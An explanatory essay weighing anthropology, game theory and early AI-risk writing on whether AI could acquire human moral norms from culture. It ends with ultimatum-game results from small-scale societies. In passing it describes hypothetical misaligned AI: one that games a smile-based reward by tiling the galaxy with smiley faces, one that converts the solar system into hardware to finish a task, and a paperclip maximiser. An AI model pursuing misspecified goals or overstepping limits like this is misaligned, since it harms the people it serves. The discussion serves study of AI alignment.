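# Culturally Transmitted Moral Norms and the Genetic Argument for Unkind AI

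## Genes, culture and the question about AI

The genetic argument for unkind AI, or the genetic framing for short, comes from the early literature on AI risk. According to this argument, people care about one another because natural selection built machinery for caring into their brains, and nobody should expect kindness from an AI that lacks it.

Anthropology offers a possible reply. What people count as fair, polite or shameful varies a good deal between societies, and children learn the local norms from the people around them. If people learn morals from one another, perhaps an AI that learns from an enormous body of human writing can learn them too. But it may learn what the morals are without caring about them, just as a person can read a whole book of etiquette and still not care about manners. Assessing this reply requires some biology, a little game theory and a rough idea of how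 AI systems learn.

### Complex adaptations

A complex adaptation is a trait, such as a bird's wing, that evolves by natural selection and depends on many genes working together. Nearly every member of a species has it, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, uses simple arithmetic to explain why (Yudkowsky (2008), *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*). Suppose a trait needs six genes, and one animal in ten carries each gene, independently of the others. The chance that a given animal has all six is 0.1 to the sixth power, or one in a million. The complete trait almost never appears, so selection has almost no opportunity to favour it.

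Complex traits have to arise gradually. One gene spreads because it is useful by itself. Once it is common, a second gene that works only alongside it becomes useful and spreads too, then a third that depends on both. By the time dozens of genes support the trait, almost every member of the species has it. Small differences remain. One bird may have slightly smoother feathers than another, but both have wings.

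A commenter under the essay objected that the first gene need not be nearly universal before the second can spread. That seems right. If a fifth of the population carries the first gene, the second helps one in five of its own carriers, so selection still favors it, though more weakly, as long as it doesn't harm the other four. The objection bears more on how the trait evolves than on its end state. Yudkowsky applies the rule to the brain, including the wiring behind joy, fear and anger, and allows one exception, for differences between the sexes.

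Universal machinery can still produce varied behaviour. *Beyond nature versus culture* (Nettle, 2009) gives the example of grasshoppers. Many species have green and dark forms, and a young insect grows into whichever form matches its surroundings, dark on burnt ground and green on grass. Their genes fix the rule that links colour to background, so the offspring of dark parents turn green if they are moved to a meadow.

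### Moral emotions and social norms

A moral emotion is a feeling, such as guilt, shame, sympathy or indignation, that moves people to keep or enforce standards of conduct. Guilt often prompts people to make amends, according to *Norms and the Flexibility of Moral Action*, a review of research on moral behaviour. For example, someone who snaps at a colleague may feel bad about it and later apologise.

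The psychologist Jonathan Haidt identifies the moral emotions by two features, both matters of degree (Haidt (2003), *The Moral Emotions*). Events that do not affect the person can trigger them, as when a reader gets angry about an injustice to a stranger. They also incline the person towards acts that help others or uphold the social order. Many of these acts are not nice, since shaming a cheat counts as much as comforting a victim. As a quicker test, Haidt suggests that the moral emotions are roughly those that an ordinary person has and *Homo economicus* lacks. *Homo economicus* is the perfectly selfish creature of economic theory, who cooperates only when she expects to gain and feels nothing when good or bad things happen to other people.

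A social norm is a standard of conduct that members of a group share, expect one another to follow and often enforce. Rules against theft and broken promises are norms, and so are rules about how loudly to talk and how close to stand to someone during a conversation (examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, 2020). Enforcement ranges from disapproving looks to gossip, ostracism and physical violence. It also distinguishes norms from habits. Most people in a cold town wear coats, but this is only a habit because nobody blames those who don't.

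### Transmitted and evoked culture

Cultural transmission is the process by which people learn beliefs, skills and norms from others. For example, a grandmother might teach her granddaughter to fold dumplings, which is a skill, and to wait for the guests before eating them, which is a norm.

Copying others takes less effort and carries less risk than learning by trial and error, but the others may be wrong, or may be doing something that made sense only under past conditions. If everybody copied, nobody would notice when conditions changed, and anyone who experimented would do better than the rest. A copier in a population of experimenters, however, could use their results without the effort or risk. In the mathematical models that Nettle summarises, populations therefore end up with a mixture of the two, with more copying where learning for oneself is harder or riskier. Traditions should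 be strongest in those areas, and food taboos seem to fit this prediction. Across societies, they overwhelmingly concern meat and other animal products, where a bad choice can cause a lasting infection, and rarely fruit, where it usually causes a brief stomach upset.

Groups can also come to differ without any copying. Evoked culture consists of differences between groups that arise because the same evolved psychology responds differently to different circumstances, as the grasshopper's body does. Nettle's main human example is preference for body size. People tend to prefer larger partners where food is liable to run short, and thinner ones in rich Western populations. An experiment that Nettle describes suggests that circumstances can shift this preference even when nobody teaches people a new ideal of beauty. Nelson and Morrison asked male students about their preferences either when they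 were hungry or after a meal, and the hungry ones preferred heavier bodies. Making students feel short of money had the same effect.

Evoked culture is often compared to a jukebox that already holds all its tracks, with the surroundings determining which one plays. Nettle uses carpet patterns as an example of transmitted culture, in which learning creates the content instead of selecting it from a stored set. Carpet patterns cannot be evoked like jukebox tracks, because natural selection has not stored every possible carpet in the human brain.

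Hyafil and Baumard (2022), in *Evoked and transmitted culture models*, place evoked and transmitted culture on one continuum and point out that they are hard to tell apart from the outside, since two groups may differ because they inherited different traditions or because they live in different conditions. Moral variation alone therefore does not show that the content of morality is learned. If villagers in one place share more generously than villagers in another, they may have learned different norms, or both groups may have the same built-in set of responses and live in conditions that trigger different ones.

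### The ultimatum game

Much of the evidence about fairness across societies comes from a bargaining experiment that Güth and colleagues introduced in 1982. An experimenter gives one player, the proposer, 10 dollars to divide with a second player, the responder. The proposer makes a single offer, and the two cannot negotiate. If the proposer offers 3 dollars and the responder accepts, the responder gets 3 and the proposer keeps 7. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing.

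Now suppose that both players care only about money and that the proposer knows this about the responder. The way to solve such a game is to start from the last decision and work backwards. A responder with an offer of 1 dollar in front of her is choosing between 1 dollar and nothing, so she takes the dollar. She would do the same for any other positive amount. The proposer can foresee this and has no reason to offer 5 dollars when 1 will do, or 1 dollar when the rules allow a cent. The game should end with the smallest possible offer and a responder who accepts it. (An offer of exactly zero is a special case. The responder gets nothing either way, so she might accept or refuse, and both zero and the smallest positive offer fit the theory.)

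The responder could do better by vowing to refuse anything under 5 dollars, but only if the proposer believes her. His best offer is then 5 dollars, and neither of them can gain by changing plans alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The ultimatum game has a continuum of these equilibria, one for every threshold the responder might choose, as Krakovská, Hanel and Broom (2025) explain in *Fairness in the multi-proposer-multi-responder ultimatum game*. To narrow them down, theorists also require that each player's plan still be the best choice when the time comes to carry it out, a condition called subgame perfection. The vow doesn't meet this condition if the responder cares only about money, because she would accept 4 dollars once they were offered. She has to care about something besides money for the threat to be believable.

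Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) found in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* that real players depart from the money-maximising prediction by amounts that vary between societies. Researchers treat these departures as measurements. When a responder gives up 2 dollars to deprive the proposer of 8, they usually take it as a sign that she is willing to punish unfair treatment at her own expense. They disagree about the psychology behind it, and *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* sets out two main accounts. The responder may prefer that bad behaviour gets punished, or that outcomes are more equal, in which case rejecting gets her what she wants. Or she may be angry, and the anger overrides her interests.

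Offers are harder to interpret because they reflect some mix of the proposer's own sense of fairness and the proposer's guess about the responder's. A proposer who offers 5 dollars may believe that an even split is right, or may be entirely selfish and afraid that the responder will reject a smaller offer. In the dictator game, the second player has to accept whatever the first one gives, so fear of rejection cannot explain a generous gift.

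### How a language model learns

The AI systems at issue are mostly language models, programs that produce text and increasingly use that text to operate computers. Building one starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a large body of mostly human-written text. The training program gives the model a passage, has it predict the next word or word fragment, and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the correct continuation more likely. Over a vast number of repetitions, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal about how people praise, blame and apologise, because all of this helps it predict the text.

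Post-training then shapes how the pretrained model behaves. Developers train the model on examples of the replies they want, and reinforce answers that human or automated judges score highly or that pass a check, such as whether code runs. This strengthens whatever behavior earns the reward, which may not be what the developers intended.

### Three claims, and the analogy of language

The genetic framing is easy to state in one breath, but it runs together three claims that can be true or false separately.

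- The content claim: genes fix what people find fair or wrong.
- The equipment claim: genes supply the capacities and motives by which people learn moral norms and are moved by them.
- The transfer claim: a machine without the human equipment will not acquire morals that govern its conduct.

Language shows how the content claim could be false while the equipment claim is true. A baby with Korean parents who grows up in a Spanish-speaking family in Lima will speak Spanish, because the language she learns depends on the people around her and not on her genes. The family's cat hears the same conversations for years and never speaks, so the child evidently has an ability to learn language that the cat lacks, and that ability may not itself be learned.

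The biologist Francisco Ayala makes the same distinction for morality in *The Difference of Being Human* (2010). He argues that biology gives people the tendency to judge actions right or wrong but largely not the particular norms they judge by, though he allows for some inborn leanings, such as parental care.

Children typically take up the norms of the group they grow up in, whatever their biological heritage. *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality* (Kelly and Stich, 2008) defends a theory that explains this by two innate mechanisms. One picks up cues that a norm is in force nearby and infers what it requires. The other stores the norm, detects violations, and produces a motive to comply and to punish people who don't. This motive doesn't depend on expecting a reward or penalty. On this theory, the norms come almost entirely from the surrounding culture, while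 the motivation to follow and enforce them comes from inherited mechanisms.

Some researchers take the comparison with language much further. They borrow from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that children are born with basic structures that every human grammar has to fit. In the moral version, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes it, the capacity for moral judgment is innate, as are some limits on what a morality can contain, and culture fills in the rest. If this is right, a weak form of the content claim is still true. *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy inside and out* accepts that the research programme is worthwhile but finds no evidence of a specialised moral faculty.

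The equipment claim could be true even if there is no such faculty, because the equipment could be more general. Ayala thinks the moral sense is a by-product of high intelligence and rests on the abilities to foresee the consequences of one's acts, make value judgments, and choose between courses of action. Which account is right may not matter much for human beings, since they inherit the equipment in either case, but it matters a great deal for machines. Engineers already try to build foresight and planning into AI systems, but a machine could plan well and still lack an inborn motive to comply with norms.

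Even a firmly established equipment claim would not settle the transfer claim, because it describes how humans acquire morals and does not rule out another way. Language can be learned another way, since language models lack whatever inborn help children have in learning to speak but write fluent English after training on far more text than any child hears. Morals differ from language, however, because someone who has learned English can use it, while morals that govern conduct require motivation as well as knowledge. A swindler can know the norms of honesty in detail and have no desire to follow them, so fluent moral talk from a machine would not by itself refute the transfer claim.

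## How early AI risk writers argued from genes to unkind AI

Most of the genetic framing comes from one author. Between 2001 and 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it in a book-length design document, a chapter for an academic collection on global catastrophes, and a series of blog posts. He never set the argument out in numbered steps, but put together from those texts it goes roughly like this:

1. In a species that reproduces sexually, any complex machinery that genes build is nearly universal.
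2. Human emotions, including the ones behind kindness, depend on machinery of this sort. So does a child's ability to take in a culture.
3. Because everybody has the machinery, nobody notices it. People notice the things that vary, such as words and upbringing, and give them the credit.
4. A loving upbringing helps to make a child kind only because it acts on this machinery.
5. An AI has whatever its builders put into it, and the human machinery doesn't get there by default.
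6. So nobody should expect an AI to be kind, either spontaneously or because somebody brought it up kindly.

The claim about upbringing matters most for the question of culture. If a kind upbringing, or a large body of human writing, can help make an AI kind without the psychology humans evolved, it doesn't follow that AI will be unkind.

### Shared machinery and shared emotions

The rule that complex machinery is nearly universal rests on the six-gene arithmetic in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*. Two years earlier, Yudkowsky (2006) used a less extreme example in a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter published in 2008. He supposed that a trait needs ten genes, each carried by half the population. The chance of having all ten is 0.5 to the tenth power, or 1 in 1,024, so the whole trait is rare even though each gene is common.

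He compares a gene that depends on another gene to a fur coat, which is an advantage only if cold weather comes reliably. Once several newer genes depend on an older one, the older one can hardly change, because a mutation that would improve it in isolation may break the others. Some genes that control embryonic development have recognisable counterparts in fruit flies.

If this holds for wings, it should also hold for the brain, and evolutionary psychologists call the result the psychological (or psychic) unity of humankind. As evidence, Yudkowsky cites the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of human universals, traits so common that anthropologists don't bother to report them. A visitor to a newly discovered tribe may write down its particular stories, but won't be surprised that its members tell stories, make promises, keep secrets and feel sexual jealousy. Yudkowsky adds that people in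 every known culture seem to feel joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise, and to show them with the same facial expressions, though researchers have since disputed the claim about expressions.

The list is weaker evidence than the arithmetic. The arithmetic shows that complex machinery built by genes will be universal, but traits can be universal for other reasons. In the 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky jokes about an anthropologist who excitedly reports that a new tribe uses tools. But people everywhere might use tools because tools are useful and anyone with hands and some intelligence will think of them. The same might be true of making promises. Joy and fear are better candidates for inborn machinery, since it's hard to see how anyone could learn them by imitation.

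A commenter under the essay raised a different objection. Everyone may have the machinery for pity, the commenter wrote, but people vary dramatically in how much they feel and psychopaths feel none, so we can infer almost nothing from the unity of humankind about how much pity to expect from anyone. This is a fair objection if the aim is to predict people, but it weakens the argument about AI less. Psychopaths may even support that argument, because they grow up among ordinary people and learn the same language and rules, yet on the commenter's account they still feel no pity.

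### The warning about machines

In the 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky warns that humans, who all share the same emotions, can wrongly expect other minds to have them too. People evolved among other people, and they could predict a rival or a friend well by imagining themselves in that person's place. This works because human brains are nearly the same, and it fails for anything else. His example is Agent Smith, the AI villain of *The Matrix*, who seems cool and passive until he interrogates a prisoner, when he vents his disgust with humanity and shows it with the ordinary human expression. In a shorter article from the same year, Yudkowsky (2006) objects that it makes very little sense to depict an AI that has human emotions and represses them, because emotions are not part of the nature of the universe and "are only built into us by natural selection".

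Knowing that an AI isn't human may not prevent the mistake. The chapter describes a 1996 experiment in which the psychologists Barrett and Keil gave people stories about God or about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. The participants firmly believed that God could be in many places at once, but when they retold the stories, they tended to describe God as being in one place and doing one thing at a time. Those given the computer stories also slipped into treating Uncomp like a person, though less strongly.

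People who are told that an alien mind need not share human tastes may still assume that it would choose to adopt them. Yudkowsky illustrates this with old science fiction magazine covers, which sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. He imagines telling the illustrator that a giant insect would surely prefer other giant insects. The illustrator replies that once the alien has met some humans, it will realise how much nicer soft skin is and re-engineer its own tastes. But an alien that likes hard shells has no reason to want to like soft skin. Similarly, however intelligent an AI is, it would rewrite itself to be kind only if something it already wanted gave it a reason to.

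Yudkowsky then asks readers to picture a map of all possible minds, with humans in a tiny circle in one corner and nothing biological in most of the map. In his 2008 blog post *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, he adds that humans form a natural class because they share a brain architecture, but AIs do not, so asking what "AIs" will do is a trick question.

This counts against frightening predictions as well as comforting ones. One of the chapter's examples of bad reasoning is that we should not build a powerful AI because it could wipe out humanity. That leaves out whether the AI would want to. The danger Yudkowsky sees in an "unkind" AI is that it would be a powerful system that pursues some other goal and doesn't care what happens to people along the way. He thinks it would lack hatred and resentment for the same reason it would lack love, since all of these are human emotions.

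The number of possible minds doesn't by itself show how likely an AI is to be unkind. That depends on which designs developers end up with and how they get there. Almost all possible strings of letters are gibberish, but the next novel isn't likely to be, because novelists don't pick letters at random. Yudkowsky more or less agrees. He says the task is to choose one particular design whose good effects someone can vouch for, and he dismisses the claim that this is impossible, since human beings are minds too and some of them are nice.

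In 2006, Yudkowsky worried that researchers might accumulate working algorithms without deeply understanding how the whole system worked, and still believe that it would be friendly. This describes fairly well how developers now build language models. But pretraining pulls a model towards human patterns of speech and thought, and his 2006 account includes nothing that has this effect.

### The detached lever

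Builders might try to make up for the missing machinery by giving the AI a good upbringing. Yudkowsky had often heard this proposal, and he answers it in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008). The name comes from the plot of an old television show, which he knew only secondhand. Some aliens have ships that can dematerialise and fly through asteroids. The heroes capture one, and their captain pries a lever off the bridge and takes it home, after which his own ship can dematerialise too.

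A word is like a lever connected to hidden machinery. Reading "apple" activates what a person's brain has stored from seeing, cutting up and eating apples. When a programmer types the same letters into a database, the database has no such experience for them to activate. Yudkowsky is reasonably confident that if machinery made of carbon can handle apples, machinery made of silicon can too, but somebody has to supply it. People forget this because they see the lever move, while the machinery stays hidden and never changes.

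He makes the same point about genes with another example involving fur, an animal that grows a thick coat whenever the weather turns cold. This animal needs everything required to grow fur, plus a way to sense the cold and a connection between that sensor and fur growth. An animal that grows the same fur all year doesn't need the sensor or the connection. The conditional response therefore takes more genetic machinery than the unconditional one, even though it looks more like a product of the environment.

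Yudkowsky treats absorbing a culture as a conditional response, like growing a fur coat in cold weather. If upbringing alone could instill a culture, he argues, it should work on other animals, and he invites the reader to try raising a fish as a Mormon or sending a lizard to college. He also argues that children do more than copy what is around them.

One example is creole languages. He writes that children who grow up hearing a mixture of makeshift languages without proper syntax will come to speak a true language with proper syntax. They must be adding something the adults didn't give them. Linguists disagree about how much of a creole's grammar children invent and how much comes from the languages their parents already spoke, so the example is less clear-cut than the essay suggests.

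Yudkowsky's other example is the Soviet Union. He writes that no amount of "scowling posters and childhood indoctrination" could turn children into perfect Soviet workers and bureaucrats, because humans have no inborn response that produces selflessness in any known childhood environment. He offers no evidence beyond the failure itself, which has other possible explanations. If the children's parents and neighbours looked after their own interests, the children may have learned to do the same. In that case, the example would show cultural transmission working, but passing on the adults' norms instead of the state's.

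Yudkowsky argues that raising an AI with loving and occasionally strict parents would not by itself make it kind. In a human child, such parenting triggers psychological machinery that took millions of years to evolve, and an AI doesn't have that machinery. He thinks it absurd to suppose that programmers would write it in, since they would have to craft, line by line, the response that makes a neglected child sullen and rebellious. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would still have that goal after a happy childhood. He also argues that a conditional response is more complicated than an unconditional one, so it should be easier to program an AI to be nice than to program one that becomes nice if its parents are kind, and anyone who can't do the first certainly can't do the second.

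### What the essay claims about genes and culture

Yudkowsky makes the equipment claim, which is weaker than the claim that genes dictate morality. He grants that human culture "genuinely contains a whole bunch of complexity" and insists only that people acquire it through a response that their genes make possible.

He also accepts a weak form of the content claim. He thinks humans who grew up in an alien culture would probably end up with one that looked much more human than the original. He also finds it clear enough why people might have an innate tendency to return kindness for kindness and hatred for hatred, a strategy game theorists call tit for tat. On this view, genes limit what a culture can teach and make some lessons easier than others, but leave much open. He notes that abused children are much more likely to abuse their own children, yet many grow up to be upstanding adults.

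He also doesn't quite make the transfer claim, which would rule out any machine without the human equipment. He doesn't want to copy that equipment. He writes that a "naughty AI" that tested its limits the way a toddler does would be stupid and dangerous, when it could just ask. He accepts that an AI has to get certain information from its environment, but he denies that kindness will come with the information by itself, or, in his words, that it gets "sneezed into an AI". Someone has to design the process that turns experience with people into concern for them, and he considers this the main problem.

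For his view of culture, Yudkowsky refers readers to "The Psychological Foundations of Culture" (1992) by John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who helped to found evolutionary psychology, and *The Blank Slate* (2002) by the psychologist Steven Pinker. All three writers reject the idea that the mind begins as a general-purpose learner and that culture supplies the rest. The 2006 chapter also relies on Tooby and Cosmides for the rule that complex machinery must be universal and for the psychic unity of humankind. So the biology comes largely from one school of thought, and *Detached Lever Fallacy* adds little evidence of its own about how specialised the machinery for learning a culture has to be.

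The fur coat example can't settle that question, because the animal's genes already provide for the coat and the cold only triggers it. This resembles evoked culture, like the grasshopper that turns green on grass. Table manners are more like Nettle's carpet patterns. A child needs some mental machinery to learn them, but the manners themselves come from other people.

One of the essay's first readers made a similar point about multiplication, suggesting that an organism that could multiply other numbers but not 6 by 13 would probably need a longer genetic recipe than one without the gap. Another reader replied that this is true of algorithms in general, not just intelligence. That seems right, but it doesn't answer the objection to the rule. If a general method can be simpler than a list of special cases, a general ability to learn norms might be simpler than any particular set of norms.

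This also weakens the claim that niceness is easier to program directly than to bring about through experience. The claim is plausible for programmers who write every response by hand. But nobody has managed to define niceness in code, while developers routinely use examples and feedback to train language models to be polite and helpful. Such models may only talk as if they were kind, but teaching niceness through experience still turned out to be easier to start. Yudkowsky returned to the question of how much a learner must already have to become nice through experience in a later conversation with the blogger Scott Alexander.

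### Learning values from people, from 2001 to 2014

Early writers on AI risk considered machines that would learn values from people. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defines a "Friendly" AI by what it does, as one that benefits humans and doesn't harm them. He says the term does not imply copying "the human friendship instincts". He therefore already thought, seven years before the essay on levers, that a machine could behave well even if it worked quite differently from a human mind inside.

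He also expected such a machine to understand people. A sceptic might object to a short definition of friendliness by describing an AI that is asked to prove a mathematical conjecture and converts the whole solar system into computer hardware to do it. Everyone who hears the story, including the sceptic, immediately knows that this is unfriendly. Yudkowsky concludes that people have complex mental machinery for judging such cases, and that if an AI could fully understand this machinery, its designers might not have to compromise. He also wanted the AI to be sensitive to its programmers' intentions, and ideally to do the friendly thing even when all of them had got it wrong. The document has a section on teaching an AI the content of friendliness. The early texts therefore give learning a role, provided that the designers first build a system that can use what it is taught.

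Another proposal from 2001 relied much more heavily on learning. To give machines an emotion he called love, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested first training simple machines to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values, so that human happiness would reinforce a machine's behaviour and unhappiness would discourage it.

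Yudkowsky answered with a story about tanks, which he warns may be apocryphal. In it, Army researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. The network then classified another 100 photographs perfectly, but it did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it. The tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. A network trained on smiling people might likewise respond just as strongly to a tiny drawing of a smiley face. While the AI was weak, it could get that response only by making people smile, so everything would look fine. A vastly more powerful AI might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

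Yudkowsky argues that even if such an intelligent machine knew what its makers had meant, it would act on that only if they had managed to write code that made it care about what they meant. The makers don't hand the AI its code to check for mistakes, because the code is the AI.

Hibbard responded that the comparison with the tank network doesn't apply to reinforcement learning in general. By 2004 he had also replaced his original proposal with one in which people's expressions of agreement would teach the system to recognise happiness, which is a little like the human feedback in today's post-training. Yudkowsky's objection doesn't depend on the argument from genes, because a machine could learn something from people, be motivated by it, and still have learned the wrong thing.

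The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave experience a larger role in *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought many of these ideas to a wide audience. On his account, people start life with some fairly simple preferences, such as a dislike of pain, and with inborn dispositions to acquire other preferences through experience. Much of the information in an adult's values therefore comes from experience rather than the genome. For instance, people can't inherit their love for a particular person, because no gene specifies whom to love.

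Bostrom comes close to rejecting the content claim here, but he keeps the equipment claim. He argues that the dispositions evolved and suit the human brain, so they would be difficult to reproduce in a machine with a different architecture, and a machine with an imperfect copy might learn different values from the same experiences. He thinks learning is a possible way to give an AI values, but that engineers could not make it work simply by imitating childhood.

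### Objections from readers

The economist Robin Hanson, who shared a blog with Yudkowsky at the time, accepted that nobody could simply treat an AI program like a human child. But he asked whether they could at least agree that how a grown AI turned out would depend on the environment in which someone raised it. Yudkowsky agreed, with provisos. He argued that an AI responds to things because someone made it do so, and suggested that Hanson say instead that the grown AI will depend on how its makers programmed the child AI to depend on the environment.

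Neither of them was wrong, and the exchange leaves the practical question open. If two companies train the same kind of model on different text, the models will differ, and the training method explains why the text matters. Someone who wants to know whether a model has picked up human norms needs to look at both the text and the training method. Yudkowsky's reformulation is a useful reminder of the factor people overlook, but it gives no reason to think that the environment's influence is small.

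A later reader objected to the passage about programmers having to write a sullen teenager line by line, since programs often behave in ways that nobody explicitly wrote. Another reader defended Yudkowsky, replying that an AI might have drives no one intended, but that there was no reason to think they would resemble human ones. That was a good answer for an AI built from scratch in 2008. It works less well for language models, because human writing is full of sulking, gratitude and revenge, and a model that learns to predict that writing learns these patterns too. This is a specific reason to expect the model to behave in humanlike ways, some of them unwelcome.

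*The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (Sotala, 2010) challenged the idea that all humans share the same psychology. The post summarises *The 10,000 Year Explosion*, in which Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending argue that human populations have kept evolving since they left their ancestral environment and probably have slightly different minds as a result. Cochran and Harpending accept that there has not been enough time for new complex adaptations, but they argue that small genetic changes can spread quickly and have large effects. Dogs, for example, descend from wolves that people domesticated about 15,000 years ago, and most modern breeds are no more than a couple of centuries old. Yet a border collie learns a new command after about five repetitions, while a basset hound needs 80 to 100 and still obeys only a quarter of the time. The book's claims about mental differences between human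 populations are much more contentious than its claims about dogs.

Sotala's objection is based on genetics, so it can't show that people learn their morals from one another. If anything, it gives genes a larger role. It also leaves the conclusion about AI mostly intact. As one reader pointed out when the community revisited Yudkowsky's essay in 2012, even large differences between human groups would be tiny compared with the differences among all possible minds.

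In one of the post's examples, which bears more directly on kindness, forty years of selective breeding by a Russian scientist turned wild foxes into friendly animals that enjoyed human company. Friendliness can evidently increase very fast when somebody selects for it. But foxes are social mammals that care for their young, and the breeding presumably strengthened or redirected mechanisms they already had. An AI developer who rewards friendly behaviour can't assume that a model has similar mechanisms to strengthen, although one trained on human text may have learned some substitute.

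The most important qualification about culture appears in the comments under *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*. A reader asked whether the rule also applied to ideas, or memes, given how many wacky groups there are. The reply, addressed to Ian, said that the principle "does not hold for human artifacts and human memes", because people can change many parts of a design at once. Yudkowsky almost certainly wrote this reply, since the same commenter also corrects another reader about what the essay was leading up to.

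Yudkowsky's reason is sound. Evolution has to add one useful gene at a time, but a legislature can adopt a whole constitution at once, including clauses that would be useless without the others. Genetics therefore allows complex norms to differ completely from one society to the next. If people in two villages learned different views from their neighbours about how to divide a windfall, their disagreement is not evidence against the unity of human psychology as Yudkowsky described it. It would count against the stronger view that genes fix what people find fair.

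## Ultimatum game results across societies

Until the mid-1990s, nearly all participants in ultimatum game experiments were university students, and they played in much the same way wherever they lived, including Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Tokyo and Yogyakarta. According to Henrich and colleagues, their most common offer was half the money, and their average offer was 40 to 45%. Responders rejected offers of 20% about half the time. Raising the stakes to about three months' income made hardly any difference.

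In their research proposal *Cross-cultural Ultimatum Game Research Group*, Boyd and Henrich noted that many economists had come to attribute this behaviour to innate reasoning that all humans share. If those economists were right, their view would support the content claim, at least for fairness. But besides their genes, the students had in common that they had grown up using money and going to school, and were used to dealing with strangers.

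### The Machiguenga

Joseph Henrich, then a graduate student in anthropology, ran the ultimatum game with the Machiguenga of the Amazon forest in south-eastern Peru. The 2005 paper dates this work to 1996, but Ensminger and Henrich, in *Introduction, Project History, and Guide to the Volume*, place the first games in the summer of 1995 and further experiments a year later. Before he left, Henrich and his teacher Robert Boyd guessed that the Machiguenga would play like everybody else.

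*Does Culture Matter in Economic Behavior?* (Henrich, 2000) describes a people whose families produce their own food and clothing and rarely depend on anyone else. They hardly ever cooperate in larger groups, except perhaps to fish with poison, and they almost never trade with strangers. Most now live in villages of about 300, but many families leave for their distant gardens in the wet season.

Henrich explained the game in Spanish, and a local schoolteacher explained it again in Machiguenga. Each player then had to answer practice questions correctly, and Henrich left out several people who still couldn't after half an hour. The stake was 20 soles, a little over two days' pay from the logging and oil companies that sometimes hired local workers.

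The 21 proposers offered 26% on average, and their most common offer was 15%. Ten of them offered less than 20%, and responders rejected only one of those ten offers. Responders accepted every offer of 20% or more.

Henrich worried that his procedure had caused this, so he repeated it with anthropology graduate students in Los Angeles. He raised the stake to 160 dollars, which, like the stake in the village, was a little over two days' pay. The department and the village each had about 70 adults, and in both places the players knew Henrich and might have to deal with him again. The students offered 48% on average.

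After the game, several Machiguenga said that they would accept any amount, however much the proposer kept. They seemed to regard being the responder as bad luck and didn't feel cheated. Players in Los Angeles called low offers unfair and said they would refuse them, usually meaning anything below about 25%. So the Machiguenga apparently weren't suppressing indignation to get the money, and may not have felt any.

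A few Machiguenga did offer half. They said an even split was fair, although they were sure their neighbours would have accepted less. All of them had spent more time than most with Westerners, especially North American missionaries, and Henrich suggests that they may have picked up a Western idea of fairness. This pattern fits the idea that people learn such norms from one another, but it involves only a handful of people, and those who spend time with missionaries may have been unusual to begin with.

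### Fifteen small-scale societies

An unusual result from one village could be a fluke, so Boyd and Henrich recruited other researchers who already knew a remote community well. Twelve of them ran the game in fifteen small-scale societies in twelve countries. The societies included foragers, nomadic herders, small farmers, and people who clear and burn patches of forest to plant gardens. In all, 564 pairs played the game once each, without knowing who their partner was, for at least a day's local wages.

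Average offers ranged from 25% among the Quichua of Ecuador to 57% in Lamalera, a whaling community on an Indonesian island. The table gives the 2005 paper's figures for six of the societies.

| Society | Average offer | Offers rejected | Market integration | Payoff to cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 | 1.25 | 4 |
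| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 | 5 | 3 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 | 4.75 | 3 |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 0 of 51 | 5 | 6 |
| Lamalera (Indonesia) | 57% | 4 of 20 | 9 | 7 |

In Lamalera, the researcher showed responders invented offers, averaging 30%, instead of the real ones, so the rejections in that row don't show people turning down generous offers from other islanders.

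The last two columns are rankings, and higher numbers mean more. The payoff to cooperation is how much people's livelihoods depend on working with others outside the immediate family. Market integration is how much they live by buying and selling, here averaged with settlement size and political complexity. The field researchers ranked the societies on cooperation and markets subjectively, by standing in a line. Each compared the people they had studied with those studied by the researchers on either side, and swapped places where necessary until nobody needed to move.

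### Games and daily life

Many Au and Gnau proposers offered more than half, and responders rejected these offers nearly as often as offers below half. Students almost never behave this way. Neither greed nor resentment at being treated badly can explain why someone would refuse 60% of the money.

The researchers point to local customs about gifts. In these villages, as in much of Melanesia, accepting a gift creates a strong obligation to repay it, even if the receiver never asked for it. The giver may demand repayment at an awkward time or in an awkward form, such as support in a political alliance, and unpaid debts lower the receiver's standing. People there often refuse very large gifts. Someone who grew up with this custom may see an offer of 60% of a stranger's money as a risky debt.

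When a Lamalera crew brings in a whale, a designated person carefully divides it into set portions for the harpooner, the crew, the sailmaker and many others. The ultimatum game stake there was worth ten days' wages, so splitting it may have felt to players like dividing a whale.

The Aché and the Hadza both share meat, but the Hadza do so more reluctantly. A successful Aché hunter often leaves his catch outside the camp for others to find, so that he doesn't seem to boast, and the camp then shares it equally. In the game, Aché proposers mostly offered 40% or 50%, and responders accepted every offer. Hadza hunters sometimes wait until dark to sneak their meat home, and they share because they fear gossip and ostracism. Many Hadza proposers made low offers, which responders often rejected.

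These explanations are persuasive, but researchers seem to have proposed most of them after seeing the results. Ensminger and Henrich recall that the project's proposal was deliberately open-ended, and an ethnographer who knows a people well can probably find a custom to match almost any set of offers. The evidence is better when the players themselves see the parallel between the game and their customs, as the Orma of Kenya did.

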